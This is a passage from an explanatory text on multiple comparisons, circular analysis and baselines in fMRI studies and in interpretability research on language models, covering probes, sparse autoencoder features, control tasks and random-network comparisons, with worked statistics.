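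Splitting the data does not help if the researcher has already used all of it to choose voxels. In another demonstration, volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was alive or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used the whole dataset to select voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on half of the scanner runs and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the kind of judgement with more than 90% accuracy, and it did equally well on random numbers. The voxels had passed the selection partly because their noise happened to be consistent across the two halves. When the researchers kept the test half out of the selection, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, the classifier could no longer identify the judgement, but it still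 identified the kind of object about 75% of the time.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked all 134 fMRI papers that five prestigious journals published in 2008. At least 57 (42%) contained a circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte's team didn't conclude that the main claims of the papers with circular analyses were wrong, because the distortion may have been small or the claims may have rested on other evidence.

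### One test that could have been another

A researcher who runs only one test can still have a multiple comparisons problem, as Gelman and Loken argued in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013). Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans solve a mathematics problem better when it is about health care or about the military. If the expected pattern appears only in men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, or if only in women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either result would seem to confirm the original hypothesis.

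Calculating a p-value correctly requires knowing what the researcher would have done if chance had produced different data. Suppose there is no effect in either sex, and the researcher tests only the sex that shows the larger difference, at a threshold of 0.05. The chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, even though the researcher ran one test and never consciously searched for a significant result. A Bonferroni correction cannot fix this unless someone can list the tests the researcher might have run.

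Brain imaging offers an unusually large number of such choices. In *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds* (2012), Carp listed ten analysis steps for a single fMRI experiment, each with two to four common options. Combining the options gave 6,912 pipelines, or complete sequences of steps from raw scans to a statistical map. Applying five ways of setting the threshold to each pipeline produced 34,560 maps. Some results were fairly consistent across pipelines, but others varied greatly in strength, location and extent. The pipelines are not equivalent to 6,912 independent tests because they share the same data, but they still give a researcher many chances to find a favourable result.

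### Seventy teams and one dataset

Carp generated his pipelines himself, so his count does not show how much real researchers differ. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles that offered an equal chance of winning one amount or losing another. Each team answered the same nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was significantly related to a feature of the task, such as the size of the possible gain. The teams chose their own analyses, and no two used the same pipeline.

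For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result. The share was about 6% for three others and between 21% and 37% for the remaining five. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority. For each hypothesis, at least four teams reported a significant result and at least 11 did not, so a researcher who tried all 70 pipelines could have published either answer for any of the nine hypotheses.

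The maps behind these answers agreed much more than the answers did. Each team also submitted its statistical map without a threshold, and Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that the maps of a large group of teams were strongly correlated. Taylor and colleagues complain that most papers cite the study only for its disagreement. They redrew nine teams' maps for one hypothesis. When they hid everything below a score of 3, some maps showed large clusters and others were almost empty. Most maps had a similar pattern once the weaker voxels were visible, and differed mainly in the size of the statistics. If one team gets 2.8 in a region and another gets 3.3, a cutoff of 3 gives them opposite results even though their scores are close.

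This shows that the thresholds exaggerated the disagreement between teams, but it is weaker evidence that the findings are reproducible. All the teams analysed the same 108 people, so their maps shared noise as well as any real signal. Similar pipelines would probably produce similar maps even from a dead salmon's scan, which contains no brain activity.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for circular analysis is to choose voxels without using the effect in question. A researcher can choose a region by anatomy, or find voxels that respond to the task before looking at the trait scores. This avoids the bias but can miss voxels that track a trait without responding strongly on average. A criterion that seems unrelated to the effect can still introduce bias. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe selecting voxels by their combined response to conditions A and B, then testing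 the difference between the two. If there are fewer measurements of B, its average is noisier, so selection favours voxels where noise has raised the response to B, which biases the difference towards B.

#### Held-out data and split halves

A researcher who wants to search freely needs held-out data for the final measurement. Vul and colleagues recommend using half of each person's scanner runs to select voxels and the other half to measure the correlation. This keeps the same number of people in the sample but raises the measurement noise in each person's brain score by a factor of √2. The final measurement is a single test, so it needs no correction for thousands of voxels.

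Splitting the runs does not protect against an unusual group of people, because the same volunteers appear in both halves. Vul and colleagues later conceded that a claim about people in general might require splitting the sample by person, which reduces power more. If the true correlation is 0.4, one planned test at the 0.05 level has about 73% power with 40 people but only 42% with 20. Cross-validation recovers some of the loss by repeating the split many times and using each part of the data in turn as the test set. However, the researcher must repeat the selection for every split, which takes more computing and may produce a slightly different region each time.

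The held-out half also loses its value if the researcher looks at the result, changes the analysis and tests again. It guards against chance findings only for the claim that the researcher tests on it. The 2025 study *The functional neurobiology of negative affective traits across regions, networks, signatures* measured how well a model predicted traits in a separate sample and mapped which voxels the model relied on. No voxel passed a false discovery rate correction, so the map used an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 with a minimum of 50 voxels, which left about 13,000 voxels in 88 regions. The separate sample supports the estimate of the model's accuracy but not the map.

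#### Preregistration

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before seeing the data that will test them. This removes forking paths because the choice of test can no longer depend on the results. *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* combined preregistration with a split sample. The researchers searched the brain scans of half the participants for links between ideology and the volume of brain regions. They registered the links they found, including one between social ideology and a smaller anterior cingulate cortex, and then analysed the other half. The anterior cingulate link had passed a correction for multiple comparisons in the first half, but it did not replicate in the second.

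A preregistered plan has to specify the pipeline as well as the hypothesis. The 70 teams all received the same nine hypotheses in advance and still reached different answers. A detailed plan is harder to write, and it may be unsuitable if the scans contain an unexpected artefact. The researcher can then depart from the plan and say so, but readers must judge whether the results influenced that decision. A plan also does not make the chosen pipeline correct, and the 70 teams' answers would have differed just as much if each team had preregistered its pipeline.

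#### Reporting all reasonable analyses

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues therefore call for researchers to run and report several analyses of the same data. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs every reasonable pipeline and shows how the answer varies. This reveals when a result depends on one unusual choice, which preregistration cannot do. The main drawbacks are that it takes more computing time and that the researcher must also decide which pipelines are reasonable. *Cluster failure* showed that some common settings produce far too many false positives, and including them would let bad methods influence the conclusion. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* notes that multiverse analysis assumes all the pipelines are correct.

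Combining the results is also difficult because the pipelines share their data. Suppose 55 pipelines give an average z-score of 0.5 at one voxel. If their results were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of 1/√55, or 0.13, and the one-sided p-value would be about 0.0001. If the results correlate at 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.90 and the p-value is about 0.29. Running more pipelines on the same data shows how much the answer depends on the analysis, but it adds almost no evidence about the brain.

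## Chance findings in probes and feature searches on neural networks

A researcher who looks inside an artificial neural network has even more choices than one who analyses a brain scan. A computer can record every internal value without a scanner's noise, but the researcher can test only a sample of the texts the network could process, so something inside the network can match the labels on that sample by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from this resemblance to the salmon study.

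### What a study can search

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers often call a single entry in the list a neuron. The standard version of BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, has 12 layers, each with 768 activations per token.

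Researchers look for meaning in a network's activations mainly with probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as positive sentiment, from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, often between 16,000 and a million. Researchers hope each feature stands for one concept, which a single neuron rarely does.

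A study may search over:

- neurons or SAE features
- layers
- token positions, such as the last token or an average over the text
- concepts, such as sentiment, tense or truthfulness
- prompts, including their wording and the collection they come from

These choices multiply, so a researcher can train 3,200 probes across 32 layers, five positions and 20 concepts. Checking 16,000 features at each layer for each concept takes more than ten million tests, even at a single position, whereas the salmon had 8,064 voxels.

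### A search through 10,000 noise features

Suppose a researcher has 200 texts, half of them positive and half negative, and correlates the labels with each of 10,000 features, none of which is related to sentiment. Across 200 texts, the correlation of an unrelated feature varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.07. About 500 features, or one in 20, will therefore have a correlation stronger than 0.139 in either direction, which is the cutoff for significance at the 0.05 level. The strongest correlation is typically about 0.28, which would have a p-value below 0.0001 if the researcher had planned to test only that feature. The Bonferroni correction raises the cutoff to about 0.32.

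These figures are approximate for SAE features, which are zero on most texts. If a feature is active on only four of the 200 texts and all four are positive, the two-sided p-value is still 0.12. If the test considers only whether a feature is active, a feature that appears with only one label must be active on at least 18 texts to pass the Bonferroni correction. Rarer features add to the number of tests but cannot pass. The researcher can drop them beforehand, as long as the rule for dropping them does not use the labels.

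Another option is to test the winning feature once on 200 fresh texts, where the ordinary cutoff of 0.139 applies. A noise feature then has a 5% chance of passing, and its expected correlation falls from 0.28 to zero. A feature with a true correlation of 0.28 passes 98% of the time, compared with about 29% under the Bonferroni cutoff in the original search.

But the real feature is tested only if it ranks first in the search, and it beats the best of 10,000 noise features only about half the time. Testing the ten strongest features instead raises its overall chance of discovery from about 49% to about 68%. The real feature is among the ten about 77% of the time, and when it is, it passes a Bonferroni correction for ten tests 89% of the time.

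A single Bonferroni-corrected search through all 400 texts would detect the correlation about 87% of the time, so splitting the data reduces power. But the fresh texts give an unbiased estimate of the correlation, and the result stays valid even if the researcher lost count of the tests in the search.

### Fitting random labels with 768 dimensions

A probe can turn noise into an apparent result even without a search, because it chooses a weight for every activation. A linear probe on d activations gives each text the score

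w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. Suppose the researcher wants a score of exactly 1 for every positive text and −1 for every negative one. Each text then adds one equation, and there are d + 1 unknowns. If there are no more texts than unknowns, and no texts line up by coincidence, the equations have a solution whatever the labels are. The probe can fit labels from a coin toss without a single error.

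In 1965 Thomas Cover calculated how likely perfect separation is with more texts. If N texts have random labels, the probability that some linear probe on d activations separates the two groups perfectly equals the probability of at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The table applies this formula to BERT's 768 activations.

| Texts | Probability of separating random labels perfectly |
|---|---|
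| 769 or fewer | 100% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% |
| 1,500 | 84% |
| 1,538 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 6% |
| 1,700 | 0.004% |

A perfect training score on 1,000 texts is therefore no evidence that BERT represents the property. With well over 1,700 texts, training accuracy is no longer perfect but is still too high. A probe fitted to random labels by least squares correctly classifies about Φ(√(h/(1 − h))) of its training texts, where h is (d + 1)/N for d activations and N texts, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z. With 10,000 texts and 768 activations, this share is still 61%, compared with 50% on held-out texts.

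### Reporting the best layer

The highest of many held-out accuracies is biased upward, even though the held-out accuracy of a single planned probe is unbiased. Suppose a researcher trains 160 probes, one for each of five token positions in 32 layers, and scores them all on the same 200 held-out texts, half of them positive. A useless probe gets 50% right on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. If all 160 probes are useless and their accuracies are independent, the best accuracy is typically about 59%, which would be significant at the 0.01 level for a single planned probe.

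In most language models, each layer adds something to the activations it receives and passes the sum on, so probes on neighbouring layers are not independent and make many of the same mistakes. If the accuracies of every pair of probes correlate at ρ, the best probe's average lead over 50% is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, the lead is half as large and the best useless probe reaches about 55%. If all the probes were identical, the best one would average 50%.

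The researcher can account for this correlation with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the labels, retrains all 160 probes, and records the best accuracy. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a faster way to do this for linear probes trained by least squares. Their predictions are a fixed linear function of the labels, so after one calculation per layer, each shuffle takes a single matrix multiplication. The paper estimates that 1,000 shuffles across 24 layers take seconds on a laptop. The shortcut does not work for logistic regression, a very common kind of probe. *Excess Separability* avoids the choice of layer by fixing one summary statistic in advance.

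### Control tasks

A probe can also do well on held-out texts merely by memorising words. New sentences contain mostly familiar words, so a probe can identify most nouns by remembering which words are usually nouns. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that every occurrence of "cat" might count as an adverb. A probe can solve this control task only by memorising. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

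They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units memorises random labels nearly as well as it learns real ones. Hewitt and Liang picked the 10-unit probe by hand for its selectivity, so its selectivity score may be slightly inflated.

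Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one seems best. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 compared with 31.4). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer only because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

Later researchers kept the idea of a control but disputed its design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible model simply memorises each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure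 reflects how hard the task is to learn as well as how well the probe finally performs, and the paper argues that it removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity contradicted the results of other tests. The paper's method, which has a language model answer through a prompt, scored 74.48% on the control task, making it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. This objection is reasonable, because activations carry information about which word is present, and a probe needs that information to look up a random label.

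Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds the original version for parts of speech, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to test for a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will produce the right answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. To rule this out, one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat that control.

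Selectivity does not adjust for the number of probes. If a researcher trains 160 probes and reports only the most selective one, its score can be high partly by chance, as can the accuracy of the most accurate probe.

### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried to interpret neurons by reading the sentences that activated them most. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. In questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer was most active on those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the neuron's top sentences described events on particular dates. In novels, its top sentences described people taking objects out of a coat, pocket or briefcase.

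Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was a neuron's top ten or a random selection. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), compared with 4 of 29 random sets (14%). But they also saw a pattern for 27 of 33 random directions (82%), which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the neurons. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

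Correcting for multiple comparisons would not have helped, because the song pattern was not an accident of sampling. More Quora questions would probably have shown the same pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and that each collection occupies its own region of the activation space. The most extreme sentences in almost any direction are therefore likely to be close together and have something in common. Researchers can catch the mistake by testing on a different collection, but not by testing on held-out data from the same one.

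For each neuron, they also sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four.

That 1.9% is far more than chance would produce. Five groups in random order rise or fall steadily 1.7% of the time (2 of 120 orders) in one collection, but the chance of this happening in four independent collections is about one in 13 million. Chance would therefore produce 0.05 such pairs among roughly 700,000, and Bolukbasi and colleagues found about 13,000. This means some directions in BERT keep a stable relationship with particular words. Words such as "can", "is" and "are" top the list, so some of these directions may track the style or length of a sentence rather than a concept.

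*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tries to avoid the illusion by drawing prompts from the Pile, a large mixture of text collections, and checking that each neuron's top prompts come from at least two of those collections. This is a fairly weak safeguard, because a pattern can hold in two kinds of text and fail in a third.

### SAE features on held-out data

SAEs are meant to provide more meaningful units than neurons, so their features should make good inputs for probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes on the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes in the training texts. For each dataset, they chose the best method on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They point out that choosing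 by test score could have made SAEs look better simply because there were many to try.

The score was AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one. An SAE probe did best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also did not help when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

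Kantamneni and colleagues had made two earlier choices based on performance. They used average test scores to narrow down the SAEs, which favours SAEs, and chose a layer where ordinary probes did best, which favours ordinary probes. Each choice was among a few settings, with results averaged over many datasets, so neither is likely to have changed the conclusion.

This result contradicts a 2024 report by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, who found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. In the new study, SAE probes won on only 2.2% of datasets when both kinds of probe used the last token. When the SAE probes could use every token, as in the earlier report, they won on 19.6%. Their share fell to 8.7% when ordinary probes could also use every token effectively. Kantamneni and colleagues could not test the original dataset, so they can't determine whether it was an exception or the earlier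 baseline was too weak.

Individual features had problems that a search on one dataset would miss. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but 0.64 in French translations. Another distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it mostly responded to punctuation. In that dataset, the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

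A third feature picked out headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.78, although it seemed to respond to strings of numbers. It was the best of 128 candidates, but chance can't explain its score, because the best of 128 useless features would reach only about 0.53 on a balanced test set of average size (1,945 texts). The association is almost certainly real and would survive a correction for multiple comparisons, but it doesn't show that the feature represents Obama.

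*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests for this kind of mistake. Researchers had identified "reasoning" features by comparing activations on step-by-step reasoning with activations on plain answers. Reasoning text also contains more words such as "Wait" and "But", so the paper checks whether inserting a few of these words into text without any reasoning is enough to activate the features. It concludes that sparse autoencoders can favour simple cues that accompany reasoning over the reasoning itself.

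Even a feature that tracks the right concept may have little influence on what the model writes. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used 7,063 prompts to select features, applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure within each task, and another 1,755 to measure the effect of changing them. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They say they chose this example after seeing the results, so it does not show how common the problem is.

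The wider results are better evidence. When the researchers switched off single features, predictions from a probe got the direction of the effect right in only 17% to 35% of cases, which is worse than chance. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in activations, were right in 91% to 97%. Correcting for multiple comparisons and using separate prompts help rule out chance associations, but showing that a feature influences the output requires intervening on it.

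### Corrections in interpretability papers

Some interpretability researchers have used standard corrections for years. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to tests on groups of neurons in image classifiers. An algorithm grouped neurons that had strong connections or correlated activations. The researchers deleted each group, measured how much the network's accuracy fell, and compared the drop with those from deleting 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They also tested whether deletion hurt some image classes more than others, and whether a single image could strongly activate the whole group.

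They combined the ranks of all the groups in a network into one p-value. Testing several networks with four ways of grouping and four measures gave 80 p-values. The procedure, with a limit of 0.05, set the cutoff at p = 0.025, which means about half the tests passed. The groups had an unusually large effect on overall accuracy in 19 of 20 tests, but an unusually uneven effect across image classes in only two of 20.

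These results apply to whole groupings. A significant result means that a grouping contains more unusual groups than chance would produce, but the typical group can still matter less than a random one. In four of the five networks, this happened with at least one grouping in the tests of overall accuracy. A claim that one particular group detects cars would need a correction for multiple comparisons across all the groups.

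Several papers from 2026 also correct for the number of tests. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tests three kinds of intervention in six models, and 14 of the 18 results pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares the effect of deleting a probe's direction with the effect of deleting each of 500 random directions. All eight of its main tests pass Holm's procedure. With 500 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or 0.016 after multiplying by eight. With 100 tests, none could have passed, so running more tests requires more random directions.

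*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) runs one main test on each of six medical language models and corrects for the six tests together. Two results are significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but one of them narrowly misses significance under Holm's (p = 0.055). The paper also labels a candidate an "anchor" if its standardised score is above 2.0, and it does not apply the correction to this labelling. The cutoff corresponds to a p-value of about 0.023, so about 23 of every 1,000 candidates with no effect would be labelled anchors by chance.

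The families in these 2026 papers contain between 6 and 18 tests, far fewer than the number of features in an SAE. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) corrects a larger search with a method called knockoffs. For every real feature, the method creates a fake one with the same correlations to the other features but no link of its own to the labels. A classifier is then trained on both, and each real feature's score is the size of its weight minus the size of the matching fake feature's weight. For useless features, positive and negative scores are equally likely, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many strongly positive ones are false.

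Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 features in a small language model and tested them against the sentiment labels of 4,096 film-review sentences. With a false discovery rate of 0.1, the test selected 129 features. Choosing the 512 by activity doesn't bias the test, because that choice didn't use the labels.

The paper's conclusions go further than this result. Enkhbayar writes that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false, but a limit on the false discovery rate does not guarantee this for any single list. Enkhbayar also describes the other 383 features as noise or spurious correlations, although a feature can miss the cutoff because the test lacked power. The limit itself depends on the assumption that the features are normally distributed, which is doubtful for features that are often zero.

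Two further checks in the paper provide little support. Selected features scored 5.4 times as high as the rest, but Enkhbayar had selected them for their high scores, and even normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2. The classifier, which received all 512 features and their fakes according to the paper's text, was 77.4% accurate on its own training texts. A least-squares fit to 1,024 columns of noise would classify about 72% of 4,096 training texts correctly. Enkhbayar's classifier penalised large weights, which would lower the 72%, but only a test on held-out texts could show how much of its accuracy was due to chance.

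### Defining the family of tests

*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a useful rule: "Families group tests by their claims, not by convenience." It puts 16 versions of its main result in one family and 24 robustness checks in another, because the checks concern a claim it has already tested.

For a probe study, the family should contain every test that could have supported the same claim. If a researcher claims that layer 17 represents sentiment, but would have claimed the same of any other layer that scored well, the family includes all the layers. It also includes every token position, prompt wording and type of probe that the researcher tried and abandoned. If the claim is that the model represents 12 of 20 concepts, the family also includes the tests for all 20 concepts. If a researcher searches several SAEs for the same concept, the family includes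 the features from all of them.

Counting comparisons generously raises the significance cutoff only modestly. With 200 texts, the Bonferroni cutoff for a correlation is about 0.32 for an SAE with 16,000 features and about 0.37 for one with a million. A permutation test of the whole search will usually give a lower cutoff, because neighbouring layers and similar features overlap.

When a researcher tests a shortlist of features or neurons on a second set of texts, the correction for multiple comparisons at that stage only has to cover the shortlist, provided the researcher fixed the shortlist, layer and cutoff beforehand. The second set should also differ from the first in whatever way the claim is supposed to generalise. For example, a feature found in English texts that supposedly responds to living rooms in any language should be tested in another language, such as French, and a supposed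 song neuron found in Quora texts should be tested on texts from another source.

The researcher must also decide what counts as one observation. If 200 prompts come from ten templates with 20 names each, the results within a template may be almost identical, and the study may have closer to ten independent observations than 200. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* acknowledges a related limitation. It collects one answer per question with the model's randomness switched off, so its p-values, even if adjusted for the number of tests, describe variation between questions and not between repeated answers to the same question.

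## Random networks as a baseline for interpretability claims

A probe that succeeds on a second set of texts has done better than chance, but a probe on an untrained network can do the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which Méloux and colleagues first released in December 2025, deals with such successes. The paper is in the programme of ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference.

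Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing. They averaged the activations over each sentence and correlated the sentiment labels with each layer's principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Some of these correlations had p-values below 0.05. To imitate the salmon study, they deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they do not expect the correlations to remain significant after correction. They also trained a probe, which predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests does not remove this result, because the activations of a random network do contain information about sentiment.

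### Why an untrained network carries information

A random network turns each word into an arbitrary list of numbers, but it uses the same list every time the word appears. Let e₁ to eₙ be the lists for the n words of a text, and suppose the network does nothing except average them. A linear probe with weights w then gives the text the score

(w·e₁ + w·e₂ + … + w·eₙ) / n

The probe's output is an average of one number per word. With 768 weights, training can set these numbers freely for up to 768 words, for example high for "superb" and low for "dreadful". The result is a crude sentiment classifier that counts words, and it works on new reviews because reviewers keep using the same words. The layers of a random transformer scramble the word vectors further, but much of the information remains.

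The comparison with the salmon is limited mainly because a random network's activations depend on the text, whereas the salmon's signal had no connection with the photographs. A longer scan would not have made the salmon's t-values grow, but more texts strengthen the evidence for a correlation in a random network. A component with a true correlation of 0.1 has an average z-score of 1.7 in 300 texts and 10 in 10,000. In a larger study, some of the random network's components could pass a Bonferroni correction and then replicate on held-out texts.

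### The test, step by step

Méloux and colleagues propose comparing a trained network with random networks instead of with chance:

1. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and record a score T, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out texts.
2. Build a network with the same architecture and new random weights.
3. Apply the whole method to the random network, including any training or selection, and record its score.
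4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B random networks.
5. Count the random networks that score at least T. The p-value is (1 + that count)/(B + 1).

The formula is the same as in a permutation test, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of random networks. The first version of the paper used 20, so the minimum was 1/21, or about 0.048, and a layer could be significant at 0.05 only if it beat all 20. The latest version uses 100, which lowers the minimum to 0.0099, and a layer can still be significant if up to four random networks match or beat it.

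A hundred random networks are too few for a Bonferroni correction across BERT's 13 layers, counting the embeddings as a layer. The cutoff would be 0.05/13, or 1/260, and a p-value that low requires at least 259 random networks. Any layer that passed with 100 therefore passed without this correction.

Other corrections need fewer random networks. If three layers each beat all 100 networks, they pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, because their p-values of 0.0099 are below the third-rank cutoff of 3 × 0.05/13, or 0.0115. The analyst can also put all the layers on a common scale, record only the best layer's score from each random network, and compare every trained layer with those 100 maxima. Like a permutation test on a brain map, this accounts for the whole search, and the smallest possible p-value stays at 0.0099 however many layers there are.

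Because every network processes the same texts, the p-value accounts for variation between sets of random weights but not between samples of text. A trained network is already known to differ from a random one, so a significant result shows only that this particular score reflects the difference.

The amount of compute needed depends on the method. A linear probe trains in seconds, but a test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) requires training a new SAE for every random network and layer. A researcher with enough compute for only one random network can report the difference in scores, but the p-value cannot be lower than 1/2.

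### Sentiment, parts of speech and place names

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks in each.

The sentiment test used 1,000 film-review sentences and ten-fold cross-validation. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was distinguishable from the random networks at a threshold of 0.05. So for each layer, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one.

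BERT may still represent sentiment despite this result. Its lead over the random networks grew in the later layers, and the test may have lacked statistical power. Each probe trained on only 900 sentences at a time, so few that it could fit even random labels, and this overfitting could have obscured a real difference.

The second task was to identify parts of speech in 500 sentences of CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of annotated text. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only those layers beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline that always picks the most common label. Random layers preserve enough information about each word for a probe to guess most parts of speech. The trained network's other layers also contain this information, as Méloux and colleagues point out, so the relevant measure is how much accuracy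 the trained network adds over a random one.

The third task came from a 2024 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who looked for "world models" inside language models. Méloux and colleagues ran place names through Pythia-160m, a small language model, and trained a regression to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They scored the regression by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it predicts. Here they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and randomised only the transformer blocks that process them.

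The R² figures in the first version's text were inconsistent. In the latest version, the embeddings alone give an R² of about 0.45, far above random guessing, perhaps partly because fragments such as "burg" and "ville" are more common in some countries than in others. R² drops to about 0.38 after the embeddings pass through random blocks. The trained network's final layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations.

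Méloux and colleagues conclude that the model learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings already contain. The test alone does not establish this, because random blocks damage the information in the embeddings. A trained network that only preserved the embeddings' R² of 0.45 would still beat a baseline of 0.38. To support the conclusion, the final layers must also score above 0.45. A lead of 25 standard deviations can also be small in absolute terms. If the lead was 0.07, the standard deviation among the random networks was about 0.003.

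### What each baseline rules out

Shuffled labels, fully random networks and random blocks with trained embeddings are all reasonable baselines, but they rule out different explanations.

| Baseline | What stays the same | What beating it rules out | What could still explain the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Trained network and texts | Chance matches and overfitting | Information about the input words that any network would pass on |
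| Random weights throughout | Architecture, texts and labels | Input information that survives random layers | What training stored in the embeddings |
| Trained embeddings, random blocks | Architecture, texts, labels and embeddings | Embedding information that survives random blocks | Trained blocks that preserve the embeddings but add nothing |

These baselines don't show whether the network uses the information, and they don't rule out shortcuts, such as punctuation that happens to correlate with the label. Shuffling the labels of whole texts also doesn't account for memorised words, though the control tasks described earlier do.

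A network can learn a lot of geography and still fail to beat the baseline with trained embeddings, because training shaped the embeddings too. This baseline is the right comparison for a claim about what the blocks compute, but it is too strict for the claim that the model as a whole has learned where places are.

Méloux and colleagues list other options, including resetting a single block, using a partly trained copy of the network and randomly rotating the activations. Rotation is useless as a baseline for an ordinary linear probe. If Q is a rotation, (Qw)·(Qx) = w·x, so a probe with rotated weights makes the same predictions from the rotated activations. Every rotated network would score the same as the original, giving a p-value of 1. But rotation is a sensible baseline for a claim that a single neuron represents a concept, because it mixes that neuron with all the others.

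### Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders

Researchers were comparing trained networks with random ones years before anyone likened these comparisons to the dead-salmon study. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a classifier's answer. They found that the maps could still look plausible after the network's weights were randomised. A map that mostly traces the outlines of objects in an image will look sensible whatever the weights are, because the outlines are already in the image.

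Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the normal trained model
- a model in which they replaced every weight with random noise, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
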